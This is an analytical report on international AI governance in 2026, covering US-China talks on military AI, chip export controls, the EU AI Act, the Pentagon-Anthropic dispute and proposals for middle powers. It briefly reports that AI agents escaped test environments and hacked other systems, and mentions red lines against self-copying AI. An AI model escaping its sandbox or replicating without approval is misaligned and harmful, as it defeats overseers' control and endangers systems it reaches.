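The next day Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, told CNBC that the leaders had also agreed on military AI. Faisal (2026), in *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI*, quotes him as saying that humans should be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes", and that SI should not be autonomous "for major military actions". These are different rules. If a ship's defences automatically shot down an incoming missile because no sailor could react in time, the first rule would forbid this unless someone approved each shot, but the second would probably allow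 it.

The understanding appeared in no written statement after the talks. Xinhua's *Си Цзиньпин встретился с Д. Трампом в китайском городе Шэньчжэнь* (2026), a Russian-language version of the official Chinese account, has only a more general remark by Xi. The American and Chinese accounts of the September and November meetings differ in several ways:

| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
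|---|---|---|
| Name of the technology | Both leaders agreed to call it "super intelligence" | "AI" |
| Next exchange of views | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Human control | Both leaders agreed on it for military decisions | Xi said the two countries should ensure it for AI in general |
| Status of that point | An agreement, described in an interview | Something China urged, in an official text |

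The Trump administration uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general, while most researchers use the term more narrowly. A rule about super intelligence might therefore cover every targeting program in use today or only machines that nobody has built.

The Chinese text does not mention the understanding on military AI, but that does not prove Bessent was wrong. In May the White House reported that Trump and Xi had agreed that Iran could not have a nuclear weapon, but Chinese statements did not confirm this, according to the Arms Control Association's *Trump Claims to Discuss Arms Control in China*. In September China's own list included a softer version, that Iran should honour its commitment not to develop one. The understanding on military AI may also appear in writing later, perhaps in weaker words. As Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military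 AI*, neither side has yet explained how it would work.

At a conference on military AI in Spain in February 2026, only 35 of 85 countries endorsed a set of voluntary principles, and the United States and China were not among them.

### Chips and a world AI body

Both governments kept competing while they talked. In October 2022 the United States had restricted the sale of the most advanced AI chips, and the machines that make them, to China. The official aim was to keep the chips from China's armed forces, but Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, had said a few weeks earlier that America must keep "as large of a lead as possible" in such technologies. When the American company Nvidia designed slightly weaker chips for the Chinese market, the United States tightened the rules to cover them.

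Trump has both loosened and tightened limits on chip sales to China. His government blocked sales of one of Nvidia's weaker chips in April 2025 and allowed them again in July. That December he said Nvidia could sell China a much stronger chip if the government received a quarter of the revenue. Supporters argued that these sales would keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology. The United States tightened its limits again just before the Shenzhen meeting, according to BigGo Finance.

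China discouraged its companies from buying some of the chips that the United States was willing to sell. It also limits exports of rare earths, metals that electronics and weapons makers need. In September the two governments were still discussing American complaints about supply. Chinese commentators cited by Asia Times claim that more American controls will only push Chinese firms towards self-sufficiency. The two leaders extended their trade truce by two months in September but left technology restrictions for later talks, according to *Five key takeaways from Trump's summit with Xi Jinping in Washington* (2026).

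The United States has also shown that it can restrict access to frontier AI worldwide without a treaty. The Washington Examiner reports that the Trump administration pressed Anthropic to disable access to two of its most capable models everywhere, after a hacking incident linked to China.

In July 2025 China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed a World AI Cooperation Organisation, probably with headquarters in Shanghai. He warned that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies. A year later China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mostly poorer ones, according to Asia Times. The offer of wider access to AI appeals to governments that fear being left behind. It would also give China influence over the rules and bring its companies more customers.

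### What each side says it wants

American officials argue that international rules would slow a technology that brings growth and power, and might put foreign bureaucrats in charge of it. Kratsios welcomed the dialogue with China but wrote that it must not "drift toward global governance", and he rejected "a globalist scheme of control". The United States also asked the Group of 20 leading economies not to govern AI, according to Stan. This position leaves room for bilateral agreements, in which the United States can veto any term.

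China says it wants equal treatment and shared rules under the UN. According to Xinhua's *Xi's state visit leads to new progress in constructive China-U.S. relationship* (2026), Foreign Minister Wang Yi said that fairness between China and the United States includes "not seeking unilateral absolute advantage", and asked the United States to treat Chinese companies fairly. China is behind in chips, so it has an obvious interest in this principle, which would be an argument against export controls.

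China has also had to give up little so far to support cooperation. No government has formally offered it a deal with caps on computing power or inspectors in Chinese data centres, so nobody knows whether it would accept one. Like Trump, Xi has rebuffed calls to slow AI development, according to *Trump hails ‘very productive’ talks with China’s Xi* (2026).

### Why there are no limits yet

States have agreed to talk, pool scientific evidence and contact each other in a crisis, but not to accept limits, inspections or penalties. Rivalry between the great powers is the most obvious explanation. It accounts well for what the United States and China have accepted, because a hotline does not affect the balance of power between them, while almost any limit would change or freeze it.

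If the United States had 50 units of advanced computing power and China had 10, a freeze would preserve the American lead, so China would object. A common ceiling of 20 would require the United States to give up 30 units and China none. Rivals have settled such disputes before. The Washington naval treaty of 1922 set the battleship fleets of the United States, Britain and Japan in a ratio of roughly 5 to 5 to 3, but Japan resented its share and left the naval treaties in the 1930s.

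Rivalry explains less about the Paris Call. Its signatories, including France, Canada and Norway, are not racing each other to superintelligence, yet they set no limits either. They may fear that strict rules would drive companies to America or China, in which case the great-power race also discourages regulation in countries outside it. They may also see little point in limits that would not apply to most of the leading developers.

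Another reason could be doubt about the danger, since governments that thought AI was no more dangerous than earlier software would have no cause to accept inspectors. Opinion in the industry is divided. The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026) reports that executives linked to Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX have urged a slowdown, while the heads of Nvidia and Meta want to press ahead. In September Trump had several top executives sign an agreement that relies mainly on self-regulation.

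Doubt about the danger helps explain why American policy changed. The United States signed the declaration at Bletchley in 2023 but refused to sign in Paris in 2025. China was a rival both times, but the government in Washington had changed, and the new one worried more about regulation than about catastrophe. Yet the Biden government, which took the danger seriously enough to put "catastrophic" in a declaration, also accepted no international limit. A government can believe in the danger and still be unsure where it begins, or fear losing the AI race more.

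AI may be too new for states to have agreed on much. The first treaty to limit nuclear tests came in 1963, eighteen years after the first atomic bomb, and the superpowers agreed on their hotline the same year. Countries signed a convention on ozone research and information in 1985, two years before the Montreal Protocol restricted any chemicals. Three years after the Bletchley summit, AI diplomacy is not obviously slow by comparison.

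If youth were the main reason, though, agreements should be getting firmer as governments learn more. Instead, they weakened between Seoul and New Delhi, when the plan for thresholds disappeared. The Paris Call used firmer language, but far fewer governments signed it. Climate diplomacy also gives reason not to rely on time alone. Countries adopted their first climate convention in 1992, and 34 years later their pledges still fall far short.

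Of the three explanations, rivalry is the strongest for the United States and China, because limits would affect their relative power. Doubt about the danger makes the rivalry harder to overcome. Time is unlikely to help unless it brings a serious accident or better evidence about the danger.

### The call for a framework within a year

On 23 November 2026, at a summit on AI safety in Barbados, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked UN members to agree within a year on a framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight. They could start with agreed safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight, according to The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026). The next day he told the Security Council that countries needed common methods to evaluate and verify risks, and that companies must answer for what they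 build. He also repeated his call for a binding treaty on autonomous weapons.

Many countries also want more AI capacity of their own. The summit's final document, the Bridgetown Call to Action, urged more investment in AI capacity in poorer countries, and participants proposed regional pools of chips that governments could share, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). As in the pandemic talks, poorer countries may insist on access to the technology in return for helping to control it. Granting access could bring more countries into an agreement, but pools of chips would put computing power in more places that inspectors would have to watch.

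A year is very little time to agree on the AI risk framework Guterres has called for. The Council of Europe's convention took about two years to negotiate, and the pandemic treaty took more than three and still lacks its most important annex. Guterres leaves office at the end of 2026, according to The Munich Eye's *Antonio Guterres urges AI risk framework within a year at Barbados summit*, so he will not be there to push for it. Britain wants to take international AI standards to the Group of 20 in 2027, according to Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l’IA* (2026), which would put them before the United States and China in a much smaller forum.

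A text that only repeated earlier promises could probably meet the deadline. Independent oversight of the leading developers would need American consent, because many of them are American. Trump rejected global regulation of AI four days before Guterres spoke in Barbados, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

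## What companies, experts and smaller states can do without the great powers

The United States' refusal to accept global rules would matter less if others could control the danger. Private companies build the most capable AI models and know more about them than any government does. Scientists have sometimes agreed when their governments could not, and smaller countries have written treaties that the United States, Russia and China refused to join.

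Companies also have political influence. In 2025 technology investors and a co-founder of OpenAI launched Leading the Future, a campaign fund with more than $100 million for American candidates who favour light regulation of AI. Companies can also threaten to leave a country that regulates them when others do not. Governments can respond by licensing companies, fining them, refusing to buy from them, blocking their exports or requisitioning their products.

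### Europe's power over American developers

Since 2 August 2026 the EU's AI Act has let the European Commission test general-purpose AI models, restrict their sale in Europe and fine their developers. The maximum fine is 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The strictest duties apply to developers of models that pose a "systemic risk", and the law presumes that any model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> calculations does. These developers must assess and reduce the risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents.

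Suppose a company has a turnover of €50 billion, a fifth of it from Europe. The largest fine would be €1.5 billion, but losing the European market would cost €10 billion a year in sales. The company will therefore accept fairly expensive precautions to stay, but it won't give up its best model if it thinks doing so would cost more than the European market is worth.

The AI Act also has gaps. It does not apply to military or national security uses, and it exempts much of the research and testing developers do before putting a model on the market. On 4 December 2026 Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month. Both companies had disclosed that AI agents had escaped test environments and hacked other systems. Some lawyers argue that the research exemption covers such tests, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates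 OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026). If they are right, the Commission can regulate a model once it is on the market but has little power over it during training and testing, when people might first lose control of it.

The Commission also has to consider how the United States will respond. In August 2025 Donald Trump threatened tariffs on countries whose digital rules he thought discriminated against American companies.

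### The Pentagon and Anthropic

A government has more ways to pressure a company based in its own country than a foreign one. American defence and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's Claude models in 2024, under terms that prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked for a contract that allowed "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two, according to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). Anthropic argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and that AI made possible kinds of surveillance that lawmakers had not foreseen when they wrote existing laws.

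The Pentagon held that the government decides how to fight wars and that no supplier should have a veto. Thayer (2026) defends this position in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*. He accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects to a critical supplier keeping control over lawful military uses. Anthropic replied that it had never sought a role in operational decisions.

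On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, gave Anthropic three days to agree to provide Claude without the restrictions. If it refused, he would label it a "supply chain risk", meaning a danger to national security, and cut it off from government work. Alternatively, he might treat the company as essential to national security and force it to comply under the Defense Production Act, a law on supplying the armed forces.

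Anthropic refused, and the government carried out the first threat. Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's products, and Hegseth told military contractors to stop doing any business with it. Several agencies cut off access within days. But officials still wanted the technology. On 4 March, the day after the formal designation, a senior Pentagon official wrote to Anthropic about a new draft contract, "I think we are very close here." In April the White House discussed working with Anthropic on its new model, Mythos. By June parts of the National Security Agency had lost access to Mythos 5 because of the dispute, according to *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access amid Anthropic supply chain dispute* (DiMolfetta, 2026).

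Two courts then reached opposite conclusions under different laws. On 27 August the California court ruled that the government had illegally punished Anthropic for its criticism. Nobody disputed that the company was unable to access, change or shut down a model once the Pentagon was running it, so the fear of sabotage had little basis. The judge added that the Pentagon could choose another supplier.

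On 25 September an appeals court in Washington, D.C., upheld the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk by two to one. The majority held that the department "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might design Claude to refuse tasks the department thought its contract allowed (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson wrote in her dissent that the law was not aimed at "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" (ABC News, 2026, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*).

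On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The company argues that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably rehear it, because it has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive since 2018. The case was still open in November, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

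The Pentagon stopped using Claude by early October, according to iNews24, a South Korean outlet that cites the BBC. It had planned to stop by the end of August, but Claude was built into many of its systems. The Pentagon expanded its work with Google, OpenAI and xAI instead.

The government could not make Anthropic drop its two limits, but the military found other suppliers that did not impose them. Hegseth had told the company that many other vendors had never raised such concerns. If four suppliers each had an independent 70 percent chance of keeping such limits, the chance that all four would keep them would be only 24 percent. A company can refuse to take part in something it thinks is dangerous, but it can seldom prevent it alone. Anthropic could also appeal to independent courts, which companies in many countries cannot do.

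### How governments could lose control

Governments can restrain AI companies only while they can find the companies' chips and models. In *The Closing Window*, Peter Barnett (2026) of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned about superintelligence, argues that governments may lose this ability before they decide to use it.

He considers a plan in which states ban training runs above a set amount of computing power and enforce the ban with checks on chips and research like those described earlier. He identifies 15 developments that could defeat the plan. He thinks five of them would be almost impossible to reverse, six difficult and four reversible. These are the main ones:

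| Development | Why it weakens control | Could governments reverse it? | Is it visible yet? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips spread to unknown sites | Developers can train models where no inspector looks | With difficulty | Yes, through smuggling and fast growth in smaller countries |
| More countries learn to make advanced chips | Inspectors have more factories to watch | With difficulty | Hardly |
| Training methods improve | A dangerous model needs fewer chips | Almost impossible | Yes |
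| Developers train one model across many small sites | No single site is big enough to attract attention | With difficulty | Partly, as companies publish better methods |
| Somebody trains or releases a dangerous model | Governments must watch everyone who could run a copy | Almost impossible | Not yet, in Barnett's view |
| Companies lobby against restraint | Leaders find it harder to act | Yes | Yes |
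| Rival states refuse inspection | Neither can trust the other to stop | Yes | Yes |

How long inspectors could detect the training of a dangerous model depends on how quickly training methods improve. Barnett cites estimates that the computing power needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. Suppose a dangerous model takes 100,000 chips to train today, and inspectors cannot find groups of fewer than 100. If the number of chips needed falls by a factor of *r* each year, it takes ln(1,000)/ln(*r*) years to fall to 100, which is 6.3 years if *r* is 3 and 1.7 years if *r* is 60.

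A model is also much easier to run than to train, since one that takes 10,000 chips or more to train may run on a few. The largest open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable hard drive, and nobody knows how to prove to a rival that every copy is gone. A government that waits until a dangerous model exists therefore has to control far more people and machines than one that prevents the training.

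This is the most convincing part of the argument, because governments can't recall published methods or copied files. The argument is less helpful on timing. Barnett admits there are no clear points of no return and concludes that governments should act early. But the same reasoning would have applied five years ago, so it doesn't settle how much they should give up now. He also judges success by a demanding standard. Governments that relied on legal liability or companies' own safety reports would need less monitoring, though they would have to accept more risk.

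Most of the steps he recommends would be much less burdensome than a halt. Governments would track existing chips, fit new ones with location devices, develop ways to monitor them, and make companies report what their models can do. Other steps would be harder on some countries than others. He would limit small buyers' direct purchases of chips and offer them remote access instead, but poorer countries are asking for their own pools of chips.

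If Barnett is right, states have decisive power over AI only for a limited time. Companies would not have that power either once a dangerous model had spread. Anthropic cannot shut down a copy of Claude that it has handed over, and a developer whose model was stolen would have no more control over it than the police would.

### Scientists between rival governments

Experts can give governments ideas, evidence and contacts, though they cannot order anyone to stop. For *Global policymakers and catastrophic risk*, Nathan and Hyams (2021) interviewed 16 people who worked on AI or biotechnology policy in governments, international bodies, companies and charities. Several put their hopes in work outside government, such as research standards and codes of conduct. One described helping a congressional aide change a few words in a directive, a change that sent a significant sum to research on the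 ethics of a catastrophic risk.

The interviewees were less hopeful about relations between states. One with long UN experience complained that member states hold on to control because they supply the mandates and the money. In their summary, the researchers describe economic and strategic competition as obstacles for which nobody identified a matching opportunity. They interviewed a small sample, found partly through their own contacts, so the interviews show a range of opinion more than how common each view is.

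The best-known network of this kind is Pugwash, named after the Canadian fishing village where 22 scientists from both sides of the Cold War met in July 1957. They met in private and spoke for themselves, which let them explore ideas their governments had not approved.

At a Pugwash meeting in 1962, American and Soviet scientists suggested detecting underground nuclear tests with sealed automatic instruments, known as "black boxes", which would reduce the need for foreign inspectors. Nikita Khrushchev took up the idea and offered two or three inspections a year, while the United States wanted at least seven. The scientists had narrowed the disagreement, but only the two governments could settle it. They did not, so the treaty of 1963 banned nuclear tests everywhere except underground.

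Scientists may have had more influence on missile defence. In 1967 the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, rejected limits on defensive missiles because he thought defending one's people was plainly right. American scientists had been telling their Soviet colleagues that such defences would only make the other side build more missiles. In 1972 the Soviet Union signed a treaty limiting missile defences. The political scientist Matthew Evangelista gives the scientists much of the credit in *Unarmed Forces* (1999). But the defences were expensive and worked badly, so the Soviet government had other reasons to change its mind.

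In 1986, American scientists working with an environmental group installed earthquake sensors near the main Soviet nuclear test site. This was good evidence that the Soviet Union would admit foreign monitors, which many American officials had doubted. The scientists could install the sensors because Mikhail Gorbachev had already stopped Soviet tests and wanted the United States to follow. Evangelista argues that Soviet leaders were hard to reach but could change policy quickly once persuaded, while American presidents were easier to reach but had to win over Congress and the armed forces.

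Unofficial talks on AI between American and Chinese experts have so far produced less. The Brookings Institution, an American research organisation, and Tsinghua University began a dialogue on AI and national security in 2019 and have worked on a shared glossary. In 2023, staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and the Canadian company Cohere met Chinese experts in Geneva. At a meeting in Beijing in March 2024, leading scientists from China and the West proposed red lines, including bans on AI that copies itself without approval or helps people build weapons of mass destruction.

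Neither government has adopted those red lines. Unofficial groups had also discussed human control of nuclear weapons for years before Biden and Xi agreed on it, but outsiders can't tell how much those discussions influenced the agreement. Unlike the scientists who proposed the black boxes in 1962, the AI experts have not yet produced a verification method that both governments take seriously. They could work on one without waiting for a treaty.

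### Two bans that the great powers refused

Smaller states can also write the rules themselves. In October 1996 Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, tired of slow disarmament talks, invited other governments to sign a complete ban on anti-personnel landmines within about a year. They did so in December 1997. More than 160 countries have joined, though the United States, Russia and China have not. Members have destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines, and legal trade in them has almost stopped.

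The landmine ban seems to have influenced even some countries outside it. For three decades after the Gulf War of 1991, the United States used almost no anti-personnel mines. But in 2024 it supplied some to Ukraine, which was a member of the treaty. In 2025 Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland gave notice that they would leave the treaty because they feared a Russian invasion.

The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons followed a similar path. In 2017, 122 countries voted to adopt it, and it came into force in 2021. More than 70 countries have joined, but they include none of the nine that have nuclear weapons and no member of NATO, the American-led alliance. The countries that joined had no warheads to give up, so the treaty has not directly removed any.

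The two bans had different effects mainly because a country could achieve more alone by banning mines. A country that clears its minefields saves its own farmers, whatever Russia does, so a ban with large gaps still saves lives. But when a country without nuclear weapons renounces them, nobody becomes much safer from the countries that have them. Mines were also a minor weapon for most armies, while nuclear-armed states think their survival depends on their arsenals. Supporters of the nuclear ban hope it will gradually make the weapons shameful, as happened with chemical weapons. The treaty is young, but so far no nuclear-armed government has changed its policy because of it.

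A ban on superintelligence without the United States and China would resemble the nuclear treaty, because it would not bind the leading developers. Smaller states could still stop the danger from spreading. In 1967 Latin American countries agreed to keep nuclear weapons out of their region, and every country there eventually joined. The five nuclear powers recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty later promised not to use or threaten to use nuclear weapons against them.

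A group of countries could similarly agree to register every large cluster of AI chips on their territory and admit inspectors. This would not slow the leading AI powers, but it would leave fewer places to hide chips if those powers ever agreed to stop.

### What middle powers could withhold

Some proposals go further and would have middle powers put pressure on the leading countries. Middle powers, such as Canada, France, Japan and South Korea, have influence beyond their own regions but cannot block a worldwide arrangement alone. *How middle powers may prevent the development of artificial superintelligence* (2025) proposes that they form a coalition to deter anyone in the world from building superintelligence, without waiting for the superpowers to join. Other proposals would have them pool their money to build a joint laboratory, as European countries did for particle physics at CERN.

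Smaller states and their companies get the most leverage from chips. Nearly all advanced processors depend on Dutch machines and Taiwanese factories, and the industry also needs German mirrors, Japanese chemicals and South Korean memory. If all these suppliers stopped selling, neither the United States nor China could get many new frontier chips for years.

Even under a perfect embargo on new chips, the chips already in data centres would keep running and methods would keep improving. If the number of chips doubles each year and better methods make each chip three times as useful each year, effective computing power grows sixfold a year and reaches a thousand times its present level in 3.9 years. With no new chips, it still triples every year and reaches that level in 6.3 years. The embargo would gain about two and a half years, which might be valuable, but it would not stop the race.

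A perfect embargo is also unlikely. Each supplier would lose its best customers and risk American or Chinese retaliation, so each would prefer the others to act. Taiwan, Japan and South Korea rely on the United States for their defence, and so do most of the European suppliers. ASML, the Dutch machine maker, gets a vital part from its own factory in California, which helps the United States control where ASML's machines go. So far the suppliers have mostly used their position on America's behalf, as in 2023, when the Netherlands and Japan joined American restrictions on selling chip-making equipment to China.

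Smaller states can use access to their markets to get companies to take precautions, as the European example showed. A coalition of the EU, Britain, Japan, South Korea and Canada would be harder for a company to abandon than Europe alone. But it would have little influence over a secret military project, which has nothing to sell. Talent is even harder to control, because democracies can't order researchers to come home, though they can offer them interesting work. Britain's AI Security Institute has hired enough specialists that leading American companies let it test their models, though the companies can withdraw that access.

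Middle powers may do more by helping to prepare agreements than by trying to enforce them. In 1976 Sweden persuaded other countries to set up a group of scientists to design a worldwide network for detecting nuclear tests. The group worked for two decades before governments agreed on a comprehensive test ban. Its design became the basis of the treaty's monitoring system, which operates even though the treaty is still not in force. A coalition could prepare for an AI agreement in the same way, by testing inspection methods in its own data centres and training inspectors. Signatories of the Paris Call have already promised to develop common tests, and they could build on that promise.

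### Limiting sovereignty itself

*What if states don't listen?* proposes changing the rules instead of working within them. It suggests a UN unit that could send teams anywhere to investigate dangerous technology, a procedure for the Secretary-General to recommend sanctions, and a "Universal Declaration against Extinction" modelled on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. It also notes that after the Second World War the Nuremberg court held individuals responsible for crimes their governments had ordered. A court could apply the same principle to officials or scientists who recklessly endangered humanity.

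*A system under stress*, by Mineur, Möller-Loswick and Olin-Pape, describes related campaigns that the Global Challenges Foundation supports. One wants the International Criminal Court to treat ecocide, the severe destruction of nature, as an international crime. Another wants to use Article 109 of the UN Charter to reform the Security Council. Article 109 allows two-thirds of the General Assembly and any nine Council members to call a conference to review the Charter, and the permanent members cannot veto that decision. But any change the conference recommends takes effect only if all five permanent members ratify it.

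The obvious objection is that great powers would ignore limits they disliked. The essay's main counterexample, the World Trade Organization, has become weaker. The United States began blocking the appointment of new judges to the organisation's appeals body in 2017, and the body has been unable to hear cases since December 2019. The International Criminal Court also has trouble enforcing limits on great powers. It issued an arrest warrant for Vladimir Putin in 2023, but Mongolia, a member of the court, did not arrest him when he visited in 2024.

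Critics also expect that powerful states would use the new rules mainly against poor ones. The essay replies that when extinction is possible, stopping some offenders is better than stopping none. This makes sense for a danger like a pandemic, which can start in a weak state, but less so for frontier AI, because the states building it are not ones that outsiders could coerce.

Selective enforcement can also make weak governments more determined to arm. The essay cites the Security Council's 2011 resolution on Libya as a precedent for overriding sovereignty to protect people. But Libya's ruler, Muammar Gaddafi, had given up his nuclear programme in 2003, and the air campaign that followed the resolution helped rebels overthrow and kill him. North Korea's government has cited his fate as a reason to keep its nuclear weapons. The essay acknowledges that limits might push dangerous work into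 secrecy and suggests that catching a few countries could deter the rest. Catching them would require the kind of inspections that governments most often refuse.

Others fear that limiting sovereignty amounts to world government. The essay points out that states wrote rules on human rights and war without creating one. That is a fair answer about writing rules, but enforcing them against the United States or China would take a power stronger than either. Whoever controlled that power could abuse it, and no other state could resist. Authority over one technology could also spread to economic and social policy. The essay accepts that this is likely for technologies with many civilian uses, and AI has more of these than almost any other technology.

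States have been more willing to limit their sovereignty when they expected to benefit and could later withdraw. The 27 EU members gave the Commission the power to fine AI companies, and each now has more influence over American developers than it would have alone. The United States and China have less to gain from such an arrangement because each already has that influence on its own.
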